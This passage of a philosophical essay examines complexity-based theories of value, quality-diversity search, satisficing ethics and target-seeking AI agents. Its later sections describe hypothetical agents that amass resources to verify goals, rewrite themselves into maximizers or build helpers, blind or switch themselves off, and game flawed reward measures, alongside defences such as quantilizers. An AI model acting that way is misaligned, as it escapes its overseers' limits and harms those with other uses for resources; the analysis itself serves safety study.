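Quality-diversity algorithms search for the best candidate of each kind, rather than accepting any candidate that meets a minimum standard. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the best-known of these algorithms, MAP-Elites, and reported preliminary results.

The user first chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and some dimensions of variety, such as height and weight. These dimensions form a grid, with, for example, one cell for short, light robots and another for short, heavy ones. The program generates some random robots and puts each in its cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes an altered copy of the robot there, and measures the copy. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy takes that cell. Robots therefore compete only with others of similar height and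 weight.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that take eight pixels as input and detect whether there is an object on both the left and the right. They sorted the networks by connection cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells than a conventional evolutionary program, random sampling, and a version of novelty search with local competition. It also found better networks within cells. More surprisingly, its best network overall was better than that of the conventional program, which searched only for the best network. The ancestors of the best networks had often come from distant parts of the grid.

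The user's choices decide what sort of variety MAP-Elites finds. Clune and others had earlier bred soft robots from four materials, and evolution hardly ever used the stiff, bone-like one. Adding a reward for bone might have produced robots with too much of it. Making the amount of bone a dimension of the grid instead lets the user see the best robot at each level. But nothing in the algorithm favours bone over the robot's colour as a dimension. Similarly, if someone measured performance by intensity of pain and sorted victims by type of pain, MAP-Elites would search for the most intense pain of each type.

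Even with a better measure of performance, the method would make a strange theory of value. It keeps only one occupant per cell, so copies would add nothing, which is what a critic of repetition wants. But everyone whose life was even slightly worse than the best life of the same kind would add nothing either. The method also sets no minimum standard, because the first candidate to fit an empty cell fills it, however bad it is.

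### Asking a language model what is interesting

It is difficult to choose dimensions in advance when the possibilities are endless. Woolley and Stanley had a person watch the robots on a screen and select the interesting ones while novelty search ran. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave that job to a language model, reasoning that it has learned from human writing what people find interesting.

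Zhang and colleagues study programs that learn tasks in simulated worlds. Such programs often choose their next task by learning progress, which favours tasks at which the program's success rate is changing. This avoids tasks that are too easy or impossible, but a program can improve forever at trivial ones. In their example, it might keep rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. They report that formal measures of novelty have the same weakness, because a program can satisfy them with many solutions that differ only superficially.

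The researchers tested OMNI on 15 tasks from Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, that they labeled interesting. They added 90 boring variants, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the program could never complete. OMNI used learning progress too, but it also asked GPT-3 which tasks were interesting and made the others a thousand times less likely to come up. The researchers repeated the comparison, using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3, in BabyAI, a grid of rooms with 1,364 possible tasks, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen with unlimited tasks.

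| Tasks learned (median of 10 runs) | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, although it steered practice away from them. A program that can collect one piece of wood presumably needs little extra training to collect two.

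The researchers had decided before the Crafter test began that repeats were boring. The result is therefore good evidence that the language model could recognize their distinction, but weaker evidence about interest in general. The kitchen result is even harder to interpret, because GPT-4 suggested tasks that were easier to learn as well as more interesting, whereas the other two methods used randomly generated tasks, most of which were too difficult.

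*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to invent tasks for a robot and write the code for the worlds in which the robot attempts them. One task might be to cross a bridge with moving segments, and a later one to cross a bridge that also has gaps. A check then compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. In one short run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected one.

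Faldor and colleagues then removed either the archive of past tasks or the requests for interesting ones. Each change reduced the variety of tasks and lowered a score for progress. But the score counts only tasks that a language model judges interesting, so removing the requests for interesting tasks was likely to lower it.

The result for variety is more independent because it relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Faldor and colleagues divided the embedding space into cells and counted how many cells the tasks occupied. But this count is another formal measure of difference and has the usual limits of such measures. *Gap Detection* (2026), which defines a text's novelty as 1 minus its similarity to the nearest existing text, cautions that optimizing such an objective is not in itself evidence of better output.

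Language models can also rate trivial changes as novel, so researchers who use them as judges add rules. *NanoResearch* (2026), a system that automates research, has a judge rate ideas for novelty from 1 to 10, with instructions to mark down those that merely swap one underlying model for another or adjust settings. The standard instructions in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), a study of how unstable such ratings are, rule out counting haphazard combinations of common methods as novel or giving an idea credit for what it could become if reformulated. These rules are sensible for judging research, but they come from researchers' views about which differences matter.

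Zhang and colleagues predicted that any model of what people find interesting, including a language model, would develop faults once a program optimized against it. They proposed correcting the model with fresh human judgements as often as necessary. This is a difficulty for a theory of value that defines worthwhile variety by a model's output, because the corrections make sense only if people can recognize worthwhile variety without the model.

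### Keeping the failures

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC choose what to learn, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that they don't rewrite the mechanism by which they improve. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites much of its own code. The system begins with one coding program built around a language model. In each round, it picks a program from an archive, has that program modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems.

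The method combines several of the ideas above. It sets a floor by admitting a new version to the archive only if the version runs and can still edit code. Programs are more likely to become parents if they have high test scores or few descendants, but even the weakest has some chance. After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on another test. The language model was not retrained, so the improvement came from the code around it.

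In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the method beyond coding and let programs rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The tasks included predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and writing the rewards used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers also tested a version with no archive, in which each program replaced its parent.

| Median test score | Starting program | No archive | Full system |
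|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting acceptance of papers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Writing rewards for a robot | 0.060 | 0.116 | 0.372 |

These are some of the strongest recent results for open-ended search. The first row exaggerates the effect, though, because the starting program scored zero for not putting its answers in the required format. Each version also had only five runs, and the intervals for the version without an archive extend up to 0.560 and 0.348.

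The robot task shows more clearly what the full system achieved. The programs had practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write rewards for getting the robot's body as high as possible. The full system nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while an earlier version that people had customized for the task often found the easy solution of making it stand tall.

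Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks and scoring methods were fixed and that they have not demonstrated unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Benchmark scores also guided the choice of parents throughout, so the experiment does not show what an archive would accumulate without that guidance.

In every system that produced useful or interesting variety, somebody had supplied a standard, such as a distance measure, a minimum requirement, a performance score or a language model's judgement. This does not show that value has the same structure, because the researchers kept weak programs whose descendants might be strong, while a defender of variety thinks that some differences are worth having even if they lead nowhere. The experiments do challenge the hope that a general instruction to produce new things will, without further guidance, produce what the person giving it had in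 mind.

### What mathematicians single out

A complexity theorist might still hope that people's standards track some formal property. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested this using Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. He looked at three ways people single out theorems: contributors list some as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists such as "100 theorems", and the community gives some names.

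He then tried to predict these choices from features such as the length of the statement and proof, or how many layers of earlier results the theorem rests on. Given a theorem that people singled out and one from the same subfield that they didn't, the table shows how often each method ranks the first higher. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
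|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Layers of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All features, weighted to fit people's choices | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model shown only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All features and the language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The top row gives some support to Vidal and Delahaye, since a short statement with a long proof resembles a short program that runs for a long time. The best overall weights also favour deep, broad proofs that are long relative to their statements. Mathematicians seem to look partly for depth of roughly the kind Vidal and Delahaye describe.

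The ratio of proof length to statement length is only part of what makes a theorem interesting, because no single feature predicts interest as well as the whole set of features. High-ratio theorems that hardly anyone would care about are also easy to construct. For example, the claim that White can force a win from some arbitrary chess position takes one line to state and might take millions of lines to prove. A program that maximized the ratio could produce such theorems forever.

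Gangloff had to learn the weights from people's choices, though those choices agree closely. A single set of weights retains 91 to 99 percent of the predictive signal for each of the three groups. He notes that agreement within one culture may only reflect what its members have learned together to value. His test also uses theorems that people had already written, so it doesn't show how well the weights would work on theorems from a program trying to score highly on them.

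What interests people can also differ from what is good. A historian may rightly find a civil war more interesting than a century of peace without thinking the war was better. Even a perfect model of human interest could therefore rank a world of varied agony above a quieter world in which people are happy.

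## Treating enough complexity as enough

Requiring experience or variety changes what a theory maximizes, but the theory still maximizes something. A defender of complexity could instead hold that a world can have enough complexity. A novel with forty subplots isn't obviously better than one with six, and someone who thinks the same about worlds has less reason to want the most complex one possible.

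This idea can take three forms. Each addition of complexity might still improve the world, but by less and less, so that total value never passes a ceiling. There might instead be a threshold above which more complexity adds no value. Or more complexity might always be better, but our duty is only to bring about a good enough outcome.

Treating enough complexity as enough is a kind of satisficing. As Chappell notes in *Willpower Satisficing*, economists introduced the word to describe a way of saving effort and expense in a search, as when a buyer takes the first decent flat. The theories here are about value and duty themselves, so they apply even to someone who already knows every option and could have the best one without effort or expense.

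### The four worlds under a ceiling

One simple curve that levels off is

value = 100 × c / (c + 20)

where *c* is a world's complexity. A complexity of 20 gets a world halfway to the ceiling of 100, and no amount gets it all the way. The table compares this curve with a cap of 60 and a duty to reach 60.

| Rule | Unread archive | Copies of one happy life | Mixed living world | Varied agony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
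| Complexity itself | 100 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Value that levels off | 83 | 50 | 75 | 80 |
| Cap of 60 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Duty to reach 60 | allowed, and best | not allowed | allowed | allowed |

Levelling off narrows the gaps between scores but keeps their order, so the archive still wins. It makes more difference when the theory values something else too. Suppose we add together the scores for complexity and amount of experience. With the original scores, the copies and the living world tie at 120. If both goods level off along the same curve, the living world beats the copies by 150 to 133, because the curve favours balanced worlds over lopsided ones. With the original scores, the archive overtakes the living world once complexity weighs more than 1.5 times as much as experience, but on the curve complexity has to weigh more than nine times as much. At equal weights, the agony still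 comes first with either set of scores.

The cap is more effective against the archive. If complexity stops counting at 60 and experience counts at all, the archive cannot rank above the living world, however heavily complexity is weighted. But if complexity is the only good, the cap gives no reason to choose the living world over the archive or the agony, because all three tie.

Even the tie requires a cap above 20 and no higher than 60. At 70, the archive and the agony both rank above the living world, and at 20 or below, all four worlds tie. We can choose a useful cap only because we already know which world we want to protect.

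### A ceiling on the universe or on our part of it

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss ceilings on value in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). The essay describes a "common-sense utopia", roughly a society confined to our solar system, like ours but without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want. If value grows in proportion to the resources we use well, a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly perfect future across billions of galaxies, and extinction otherwise, is better than getting this utopia for certain. Part of the motivation for a ceiling is that it can avoid this conclusion, which many people find hard to believe.

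It then matters what the ceiling applies to. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the most natural view puts it on the value of the whole universe. But the universe is probably vast and may contain many other civilizations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth value curve is almost straight.

The four worlds illustrate this. If nothing else exists, our curve makes the archive 1.1 times as good as the living world. Now suppose that the rest of the universe already has a complexity of a million, and that we can add either 100 or 60 to it. Both additions are worth very little, but the larger is worth 1.67 times as much as the smaller, which to two decimal places is the ratio we would get with no ceiling. So although the theory has a ceiling, following it here means acting as if it had none. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney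 and Thomas (2020) prove more generally that when the population our choices don't affect is large enough, many theories that don't simply add up value agree in practice with some theory that does.

The shape of the curve matters, though. If each additional 20 points of complexity halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, the archive stays 1.1 times as good as the living world no matter how much complexity exists elsewhere. A defender could choose such a curve, but would need a reason for it other than the result it gives.

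If the curve is nearly straight, the theory ranks the same worlds best as it did before. If value has no ceiling in practice, a perfect society filling the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that one arrangement of matter probably yields the most value for the resources it uses. The best outcome would then be to fill the universe with copies of it, as in Baum and Owe's tiled universe.

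A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. This keeps the curve bent, but it has an odd consequence when we are unsure what exists elsewhere. Suppose the rest of the universe has a complexity of either 0 or 10, with even odds. Plan A adds 10 in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 in the first case and 1 in the second, for a total of 21 or 11. Plan B gives the universe better prospects, since its higher and lower totals are each 1 more than Plan A's, at the same odds. But on our curve an addition of 10 is worth 33, while additions of 21 and 1 are worth 28 on average, so under this theory we should choose Plan A.

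We could also cap the value of each part of the world, such as each planet, and add up the results. No planet could then dominate the total, but repetition would still add value, since a million identical planets at the cap would be worth a million times as much as one.

### Ceilings on good things and bad things

A promising use of a cap is to limit how much suffering complexity can outweigh. Suppose each point of agony subtracts one point of value. The varied agony has 80 points of complexity and 80 of agony, so it is worth zero, the same as an empty world. If the torments became more intricate but no more painful, raising complexity to 100, the world would be worth 20. With complexity capped at 60, the world is worth −20 in both cases, and further intricacy would not raise its value. This improves on theories under which a sufficiently elaborate torture is good overall.

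It works because the cap applies to complexity before we subtract the suffering, and suffering has no cap. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much such details matter. Suppose that good and bad things have separate ceilings of equal size, and that one solar system of good lives is enough to bring a future at least halfway to the upper ceiling. One solar system of terrible lives is then enough to bring it at least halfway to the lower ceiling. A civilization settled around 10²² stars would therefore lose at least half of the available value if one star's worth of its resources went to bad things.

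We could subtract bad from good first and apply the ceiling to the remainder. The civilization's one bad star would then hardly matter. But a million galaxies of torment, with just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out, would be worth nothing, and adding one utopian solar system would make that future more than half as good as the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a small change in the balance shouldn't make so much difference. They also reject any meaningful limit on how bad a future can be, since near that limit, adding endless suffering for a small benefit could count as an improvement.

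They conclude that few plausible theories make a wide range of futures nearly as good as the best. This counts against the hope that putting an upper limit on value will make a theory easier to satisfy.

### Slote's defence of good enough

Satisficing changes what we have to do but not how worlds are ranked. Michael Slote proposed a moral version in 1984, as a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by how good their results are. In his version, an act is right if its results are good enough, even when a better option was available.

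Satisficing is appealing partly because ordinary morality seems to work this way. *Satisficing*, a short reference entry, gives the example of donating to relief work. Giving 50 percent of your income seems obviously better than giving 5 percent, but common sense doesn't require you to give the larger amount.

In his Tanner lectures, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote argues that it can be rational to turn down what is better for oneself because what one has is good enough. This goes further than saying that the best is often too much to ask. Someone who has eaten well might refuse a free dessert she knows she would enjoy, even though she isn't worried about her weight or saving room for anything else. Slote admits that the idea seems bizarre at first, given how long philosophers have assumed otherwise.

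Theologians have applied the idea to whole worlds. Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, describes three prominent replies to arguments against God's existence that all assume God can knowingly choose a good enough world over better ones. Elsewhere Tucker uses two examples to distinguish satisficing from something easily mistaken for it. Suzy doesn't much care about getting as much good as possible, and takes the good enough option because it gives her what she really wants. Mary does care, but sometimes accepts less because she has a competing reason.

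Most people who would stop adding complexity to a world are probably like Mary. They would stop at 60 because going further means paving over a forest, or because nobody would notice the addition. Those are good reasons, but they come from other values, and a theory that included those values could still be a maximizing theory. Only someone like Suzy, who would decline more complexity even if adding it sacrificed nothing else and harmed nobody, is satisficing.

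### Lowering a world from 90 to 60

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) objects that satisficing permits people to prevent good for no reason. He formulates several versions of satisficing and argues that each lets someone bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one.

Suppose a world will have a complexity of 90 if everyone leaves it alone, and a complexity of 60 is good enough. A bored man spends an afternoon wrecking libraries and reefs until the complexity falls to 60. He gains nothing by it. By this standard he has done nothing wrong, because the world is still complex enough.

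The three theories differ most clearly here. If value levels off along our curve, he has reduced the world's value from 82 to 75 and violated any duty to do the best. If value is capped at 60, he has destroyed nothing of value, which is hard to accept but consistent. Satisficing implies that he made the world 30 points worse but still permits what he did.

Defining "good enough" as a share of the best available outcome doesn't help much. If the share is two-thirds, the vandal still passes, since 60 is two-thirds of 90. A higher share has another problem, which Slater illustrates in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* with a case from Tim Mulgan. A runaway trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. You could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander named Bob so that his body falls in front of it. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills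 one, which is about 90 percent of the good you could do, so a 90 percent threshold permits it.

A satisficer could forbid people from lowering a world's score but allow them to leave it unchanged. That would stop the vandal, but it would also stop a town from replacing a cryptocurrency mining farm with a park if the ledger scored higher than the grass. To allow the park but not the vandalism, the rule would have to distinguish good reasons for reducing complexity from bad ones.

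### Tying permission to effort

Chappell replies that the threshold was in the wrong place. He thinks satisficing is meant to keep morality from being too demanding, so the limit should be on how much effort it can require. By effort he means willpower, such as what it takes to get yourself to the gym, not the work of lifting the weights. On his view, an act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that takes no more than a certain amount of effort, X, and every alternative that takes no more effort than the act itself.

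Suppose X is 10, and someone lives in a damaged world with a complexity of 60, where complexity is the only good.

| What the person does | Effort | Resulting complexity | Threshold of 60 | Chappell's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | allowed | wrong, because an effort of 10 achieves 70 |
| Reopens one library | 10 | 70 | allowed | allowed |
| Rebuilds all the libraries carelessly | 50 | 75 | allowed | wrong, because the same effort achieves 90 |
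| Rebuilds all the libraries well | 50 | 90 | allowed | allowed |

Under this rule, the man who lowers a world from 90 to 60 acts wrongly, since leaving it alone would be better and no harder. If he finds a malicious urge hard to resist, Chappell raises X for him, because anyone with adequate concern for others would make the effort to resist it.

The rule deals with Bradley's objection well, but it doesn't make the archive any less good. Chappell thinks we still have most reason to maximize the good, and he accepts that anyone who could do so without effort would be obliged to. So an agent that valued only complexity and never found anything difficult would be obliged to build the archive.

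Slater objects that the rule is also too permissive. Suppose you can save one child from a collapsing building by letting your arms be crushed, or save two by letting your arms be crushed and catching a cold. Morality presumably doesn't require you to lose your arms, so you may do nothing. But saving both children takes very slightly more willpower than saving one, so Chappell's rule also lets you save only one, which seems clearly wrong. Chappell himself wrote that it is never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount.

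Slater considers letting the rule compare acts that take roughly the same effort. Suppose £50 saves a child, £100 saves two, and every penny in between does some tiny good. If anything from £50 to £99 feels about the same to a donor, but £100 feels like a bigger step, the rule would require a donor who was going to give £50 to give £99, and then allow her to stop. But if she has to apply the rule again from £99, she must give £100, and by the same reasoning she may never be allowed to stop, which is the demandingness satisficers wanted to avoid.

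Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, replaces fixed limits on good and effort with a requirement that the ratio of good done to burden borne be high enough. This fits the collapsing building case, where a cold is a trivial burden compared with a child's life. Slater had considered a similar rule, based on the extra good that extra effort would achieve, and objected that someone who hated Bob might find it so hard to go for the sandbag that the rule would let her shoot him. How far this objection counts against Weber depends on whether burden is measured by effort or by lost wellbeing, which he leaves open.

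### Who decides what is enough

Every version needs a number for how much is enough, and complexity doesn't provide it. Chappell's number, X, is the effort a person would need to make to show adequate concern for others, according to a separate theory of when people deserve blame. A selfish man may therefore have a high X, and if he becomes kinder, so that decency takes a quarter of the effort, his X falls to a quarter of what it was. This is a principled answer for a theory of duty, but we can't use it to decide how complex a world should be, because forests and symphonies can't deserve blame.

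The threshold could be set at a share of the maximum achievable complexity, but it would then depend on estimates of that maximum. Around the 1920s, as Moorhouse and MacAskill mention in a different argument, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If achievable complexity grows in proportion to the space available, a threshold of half the estimated maximum would have risen by the same factor, and a world that had counted as good enough would have fallen far short.

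Asking the inhabitants is no more reliable. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare hopes for the future to the way people adapt to good fortune. We think life would be nearly perfect if we had some particular thing, and once we have it, we want more. A threshold set by popular opinion might therefore keep rising. It could also fall, because future people might redesign their preferences until mediocre conditions satisfied them completely.

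Probably the most natural answer is that a world has enough complexity when its inhabitants can live well, with enough to learn, make and explore. This gives the threshold a purpose and explains why more complexity might add no value. But it also makes complexity valuable as a means, like food, and a theory on which complexity is valuable only as a means isn't a complexity-based theory of value.

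### Several floors at once

The earlier floors of 50 on complexity, experience and variety excluded the archive and the copies, but the agony still tied with the living world. We can exclude the agony by adding a fourth floor, which requires an average valence of at least 0. Suppose the average valence is 80 for the copies, 20 for the living world and −50 for the agony, and the archive counts as 0 because nobody there feels anything. Then only the living world meets all four floors.

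Dropping the complexity floor wouldn't change that result. The archive fails on experience, the copies on variety and the agony on valence, so the living world would still be the only one to pass. The floor would matter only for a world like (10, 80, 80), full of happy people whose pleasures are simple but very different from one another. Anyone who wants to keep the floor has to explain why that world isn't good enough.

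The level of the floors matters as much as their number. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth only about 0.03. Requiring a future only to clear a floor on each factor is more forgiving if the floors are low. With each floor at 0.1, 59 percent of these futures clear all five, but only about 3 percent do with each at 0.5.

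Sometimes no available world will meet every floor. If we raise the first three floors in our example from 50 to 70, the living world fails all three, the agony fails on valence, and the other two fail as before. The theory then needs a second rule. One option is Slote's, which, as Weber restates it, permits an act if its outcome is good enough or the best available. When nothing is good enough, this rule goes back to maximizing.

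| Rule when no world clears every floor | Best world |
|---|---|
| Maximize complexity | Unread archive |
| Meet as many floors as possible | Varied agony |
| Meet the valence floor first, then the experience floor | Copies of one happy life |
| Make the total shortfall as small as possible | Mixed living world |

The last rule gives the result most people would want, since the living world falls short by 30 and the agony by 50. But the comparison adds points of valence to points of complexity as if they were the same unit. If we had recorded valence on a scale half as long, the agony would fall short by only 25, and the rule would rank it above the living world.

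## Agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum

Suppose we decide how much complexity is enough and tell a capable agent to produce that much and then stop. Whether it stops depends on how we write the instruction, and several natural ways of writing it don't work.

The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term satisficing in the 1950s, used it to describe people who stop searching because searching takes time and effort. Someone selling a house, for example, accepts the first offer that meets her minimum price. She raises that minimum if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come. A powerful agent that values nothing except its target may have no such reason to stop searching.

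### Counting to a thousand

Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that even a modest goal can lead an agent to use unlimited resources. Suppose an agent's value function is 1 if at least 1,000 artefacts exist and 0 otherwise. It builds 1,000, inspects them, and is 99.9 percent sure it has succeeded, so its expected value is 0.999. If a recount halves the remaining doubt, the expected value rises to 0.9995, and a second recount that halves it again raises the value to 0.99975. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the agent places no value on any other use of its resources. It therefore has reason to put them all into better sensors, spare artefacts, and protection against anyone who might break one.

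Capping the value of complexity doesn't help, because the agent already isn't aiming for more than 1,000 artefacts. Checking would be even harder if the artefacts had to be logically deep, since proving that an object is deep can take enormous effort.

We could subtract a penalty from the agent's score for each check. If the penalty for a recount is 0.00001 and each recount halves the doubt, the agent stops after six recounts, because a seventh would gain only about 0.000008. But the penalty has to reflect what the resources would be worth to people with other uses for them, and complexity doesn't measure that.

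### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent that stops once its expected value reaches a target. If it values each paperclip equally and its target is 9, it stops when it is 90 percent sure it has made ten, because its expected value is then 9. It has no reason to keep counting.

Such an agent would also accept a gamble that will almost certainly leave it with nothing. One of Armstrong's readers observed that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which meets the target. We could rule this out by counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome, but then the agent gains from every increase in certainty, and the counting problem returns.

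Armstrong's own objection is that a satisficer has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. Let U be the quantity it values and E the expected value. Unless others punish maximizers,

E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

because a maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If rewriting its own code is simpler than working out a detailed plan, the satisficer may do that and leave the plan to its new self.

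Another reader, BruceyB, gave a case in which the rewrite is the only way to succeed. A satisficer with a target of 9 enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses the 9. She knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore has to become a maximizer before the toss to meet her target.

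A satisficer that already expects to meet its target is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer, so this doesn't show that every satisficer prefers to be a maximizer. But indifference is little protection if the agent can easily build a maximizer, or a helper that keeps gathering resources after the agent itself is satisfied. Armstrong also considered requiring that the expected value never fall below the target once it has reached it. He thought the agent might then blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

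### Sampling from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting how hard an agent searches instead of the amount it aims for. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a list of ordinary actions and how often people take them. It ranks the actions by the agent's measure and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*.

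If D(a) is the probability of action *a* under ordinary behaviour, the quantilizer's probability is

Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions above the cutoff, and 0 for those below it

An action exactly at the cutoff gets the remaining probability. If several actions tie there, a version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides it among them in proportion to how common they are.

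Because *Q*(*a*) can never exceed *D*(*a*)/*q*, an action that is rare under *D* stays fairly rare under *Q*. Suppose one in a million actions drawn from *D* is disastrous but scores highest on the measure. A maximizer would certainly choose such an action, while a quantilizer would do so with a probability of at most one in a million divided by *q*.

| Fraction sampled from (q) | Highest possible chance of disaster |
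|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | certain |

These chances are per decision. Over 10,000 independent decisions, an agent that samples from the top 1 percent could have a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 1 percent for an imitator. Sampling each step separately also doesn't account for the steps' combined effect. Buying one more computer is ordinary, but a long enough series of such purchases would cover a planet in mining hardware.

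*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019) examines when quantilization is safe. The paper divides an action's true value into the part the agent's measure captures and a hidden part it misses. If the hidden part is never positive, and ordinary actions lose at most *k* to it on average, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* of actions loses at most *k/q* on average. With *k* = 0.5, sampling from the top 10 percent loses at most 5 points, and sampling from the top 1 percent loses at most 50.

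The guarantee is weaker if the measure also misses benefits, as a measure of complexity surely does. Suppose it misses 1 point of enjoyment from each of 99 percent of ordinary actions, and 99 points of harm from each of the other 1 percent. The two cancel out, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless on average. But if the harmful actions add the most complexity, sampling from the top 1 percent does 99 points of harm every time. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and harms have no limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

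He also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's measure differed from what the designer wanted. A car earned reward for moving right instead of reaching the finish line, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, an agent trained to maximize the measure exploited it, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that sampled from the top 1 percent also did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

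### Where the ordinary actions come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably fine even if we can't tell which apple is rotten. But we need to know that the heap is mostly sound, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such a trusted distribution would come from.

The usual proposal is to draw the agent's options from what people do. People rarely cover farmland in mining hardware, partly because they care about food, neighbours and the view. If an agent imitates them and uses logical depth only to choose among the more productive things they do, it will probably write music or restore a library. That result would come mostly from people's choices, which already reflect an account of value. The agent still depends on that account, though it has the advantage of not needing it written out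 as a list.

Relying on ordinary behaviour also limits the theory's recommendations. Vidal and Delahaye wanted an ethics for robots and extraterrestrials as well as humans, but no record exists of how extraterrestrials ordinarily behave. A quantilizer may also do terrible things if people ordinarily do them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making agents optimize less strongly would significantly reduce their performance, because it restricts good plans along with bad ones. As an alternative, it describes limiting the planning horizon by never training an agent on outcomes beyond a set time. This gives the agent less incentive to develop long schemes for raising its score, though a short scheme could still exploit a bad measure.

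### Targets with an upper limit

Another approach is to make too much as bad as too little. Living bodies do this when they keep temperature and blood sugar within a range, a process biologists call homeostasis. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, recommend similar goals for AI. They point out that excess in a body has side effects and also harms the very thing that was previously in short supply.

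An upper limit gives an agent a reason not to become a maximizer of the same quantity. One of Armstrong's readers described an agent whose value is 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. This agent would prefer to stay as it is, because a maximizer would make too many. But if the range applies to the actual number instead of the expected number, the agent still has a reason for excess, because it gains by becoming more certain that the number is within the range.

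Unlike a cap, a two-sided target for complexity also implies that reducing complexity can improve a world. If the target is 60 and more is bad, the vandal who lowered a world's complexity from 90 to 60 improved it, and an agent with that target would help him. Too much heat damages a body, but we would need some other value to explain why complexity above 60 does any damage.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) goes further and gives the agent nothing to maximize. The user specifies an aspiration set, a range of acceptable expected totals for one or more quantities. For example, the task could be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Co-author Jobst Heitzig's wider project tries to avoid utility functions altogether (*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent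 designs*), whereas a quantilizer still uses a utility function to rank actions.

The agent first works out which expected totals it can reach. At each step, it picks a candidate action almost freely, then finds other actions that pull the totals in different directions, and chooses among them at random with probabilities that keep the expected totals acceptable. Suppose the aspiration is a complexity between 55 and 65, the candidate action leads to 80, and a counteracting action leads to 40. The agent can take the candidate with a probability of up to 62.5 percent, since

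0.625 × 80 + 0.375 × 40 = 65

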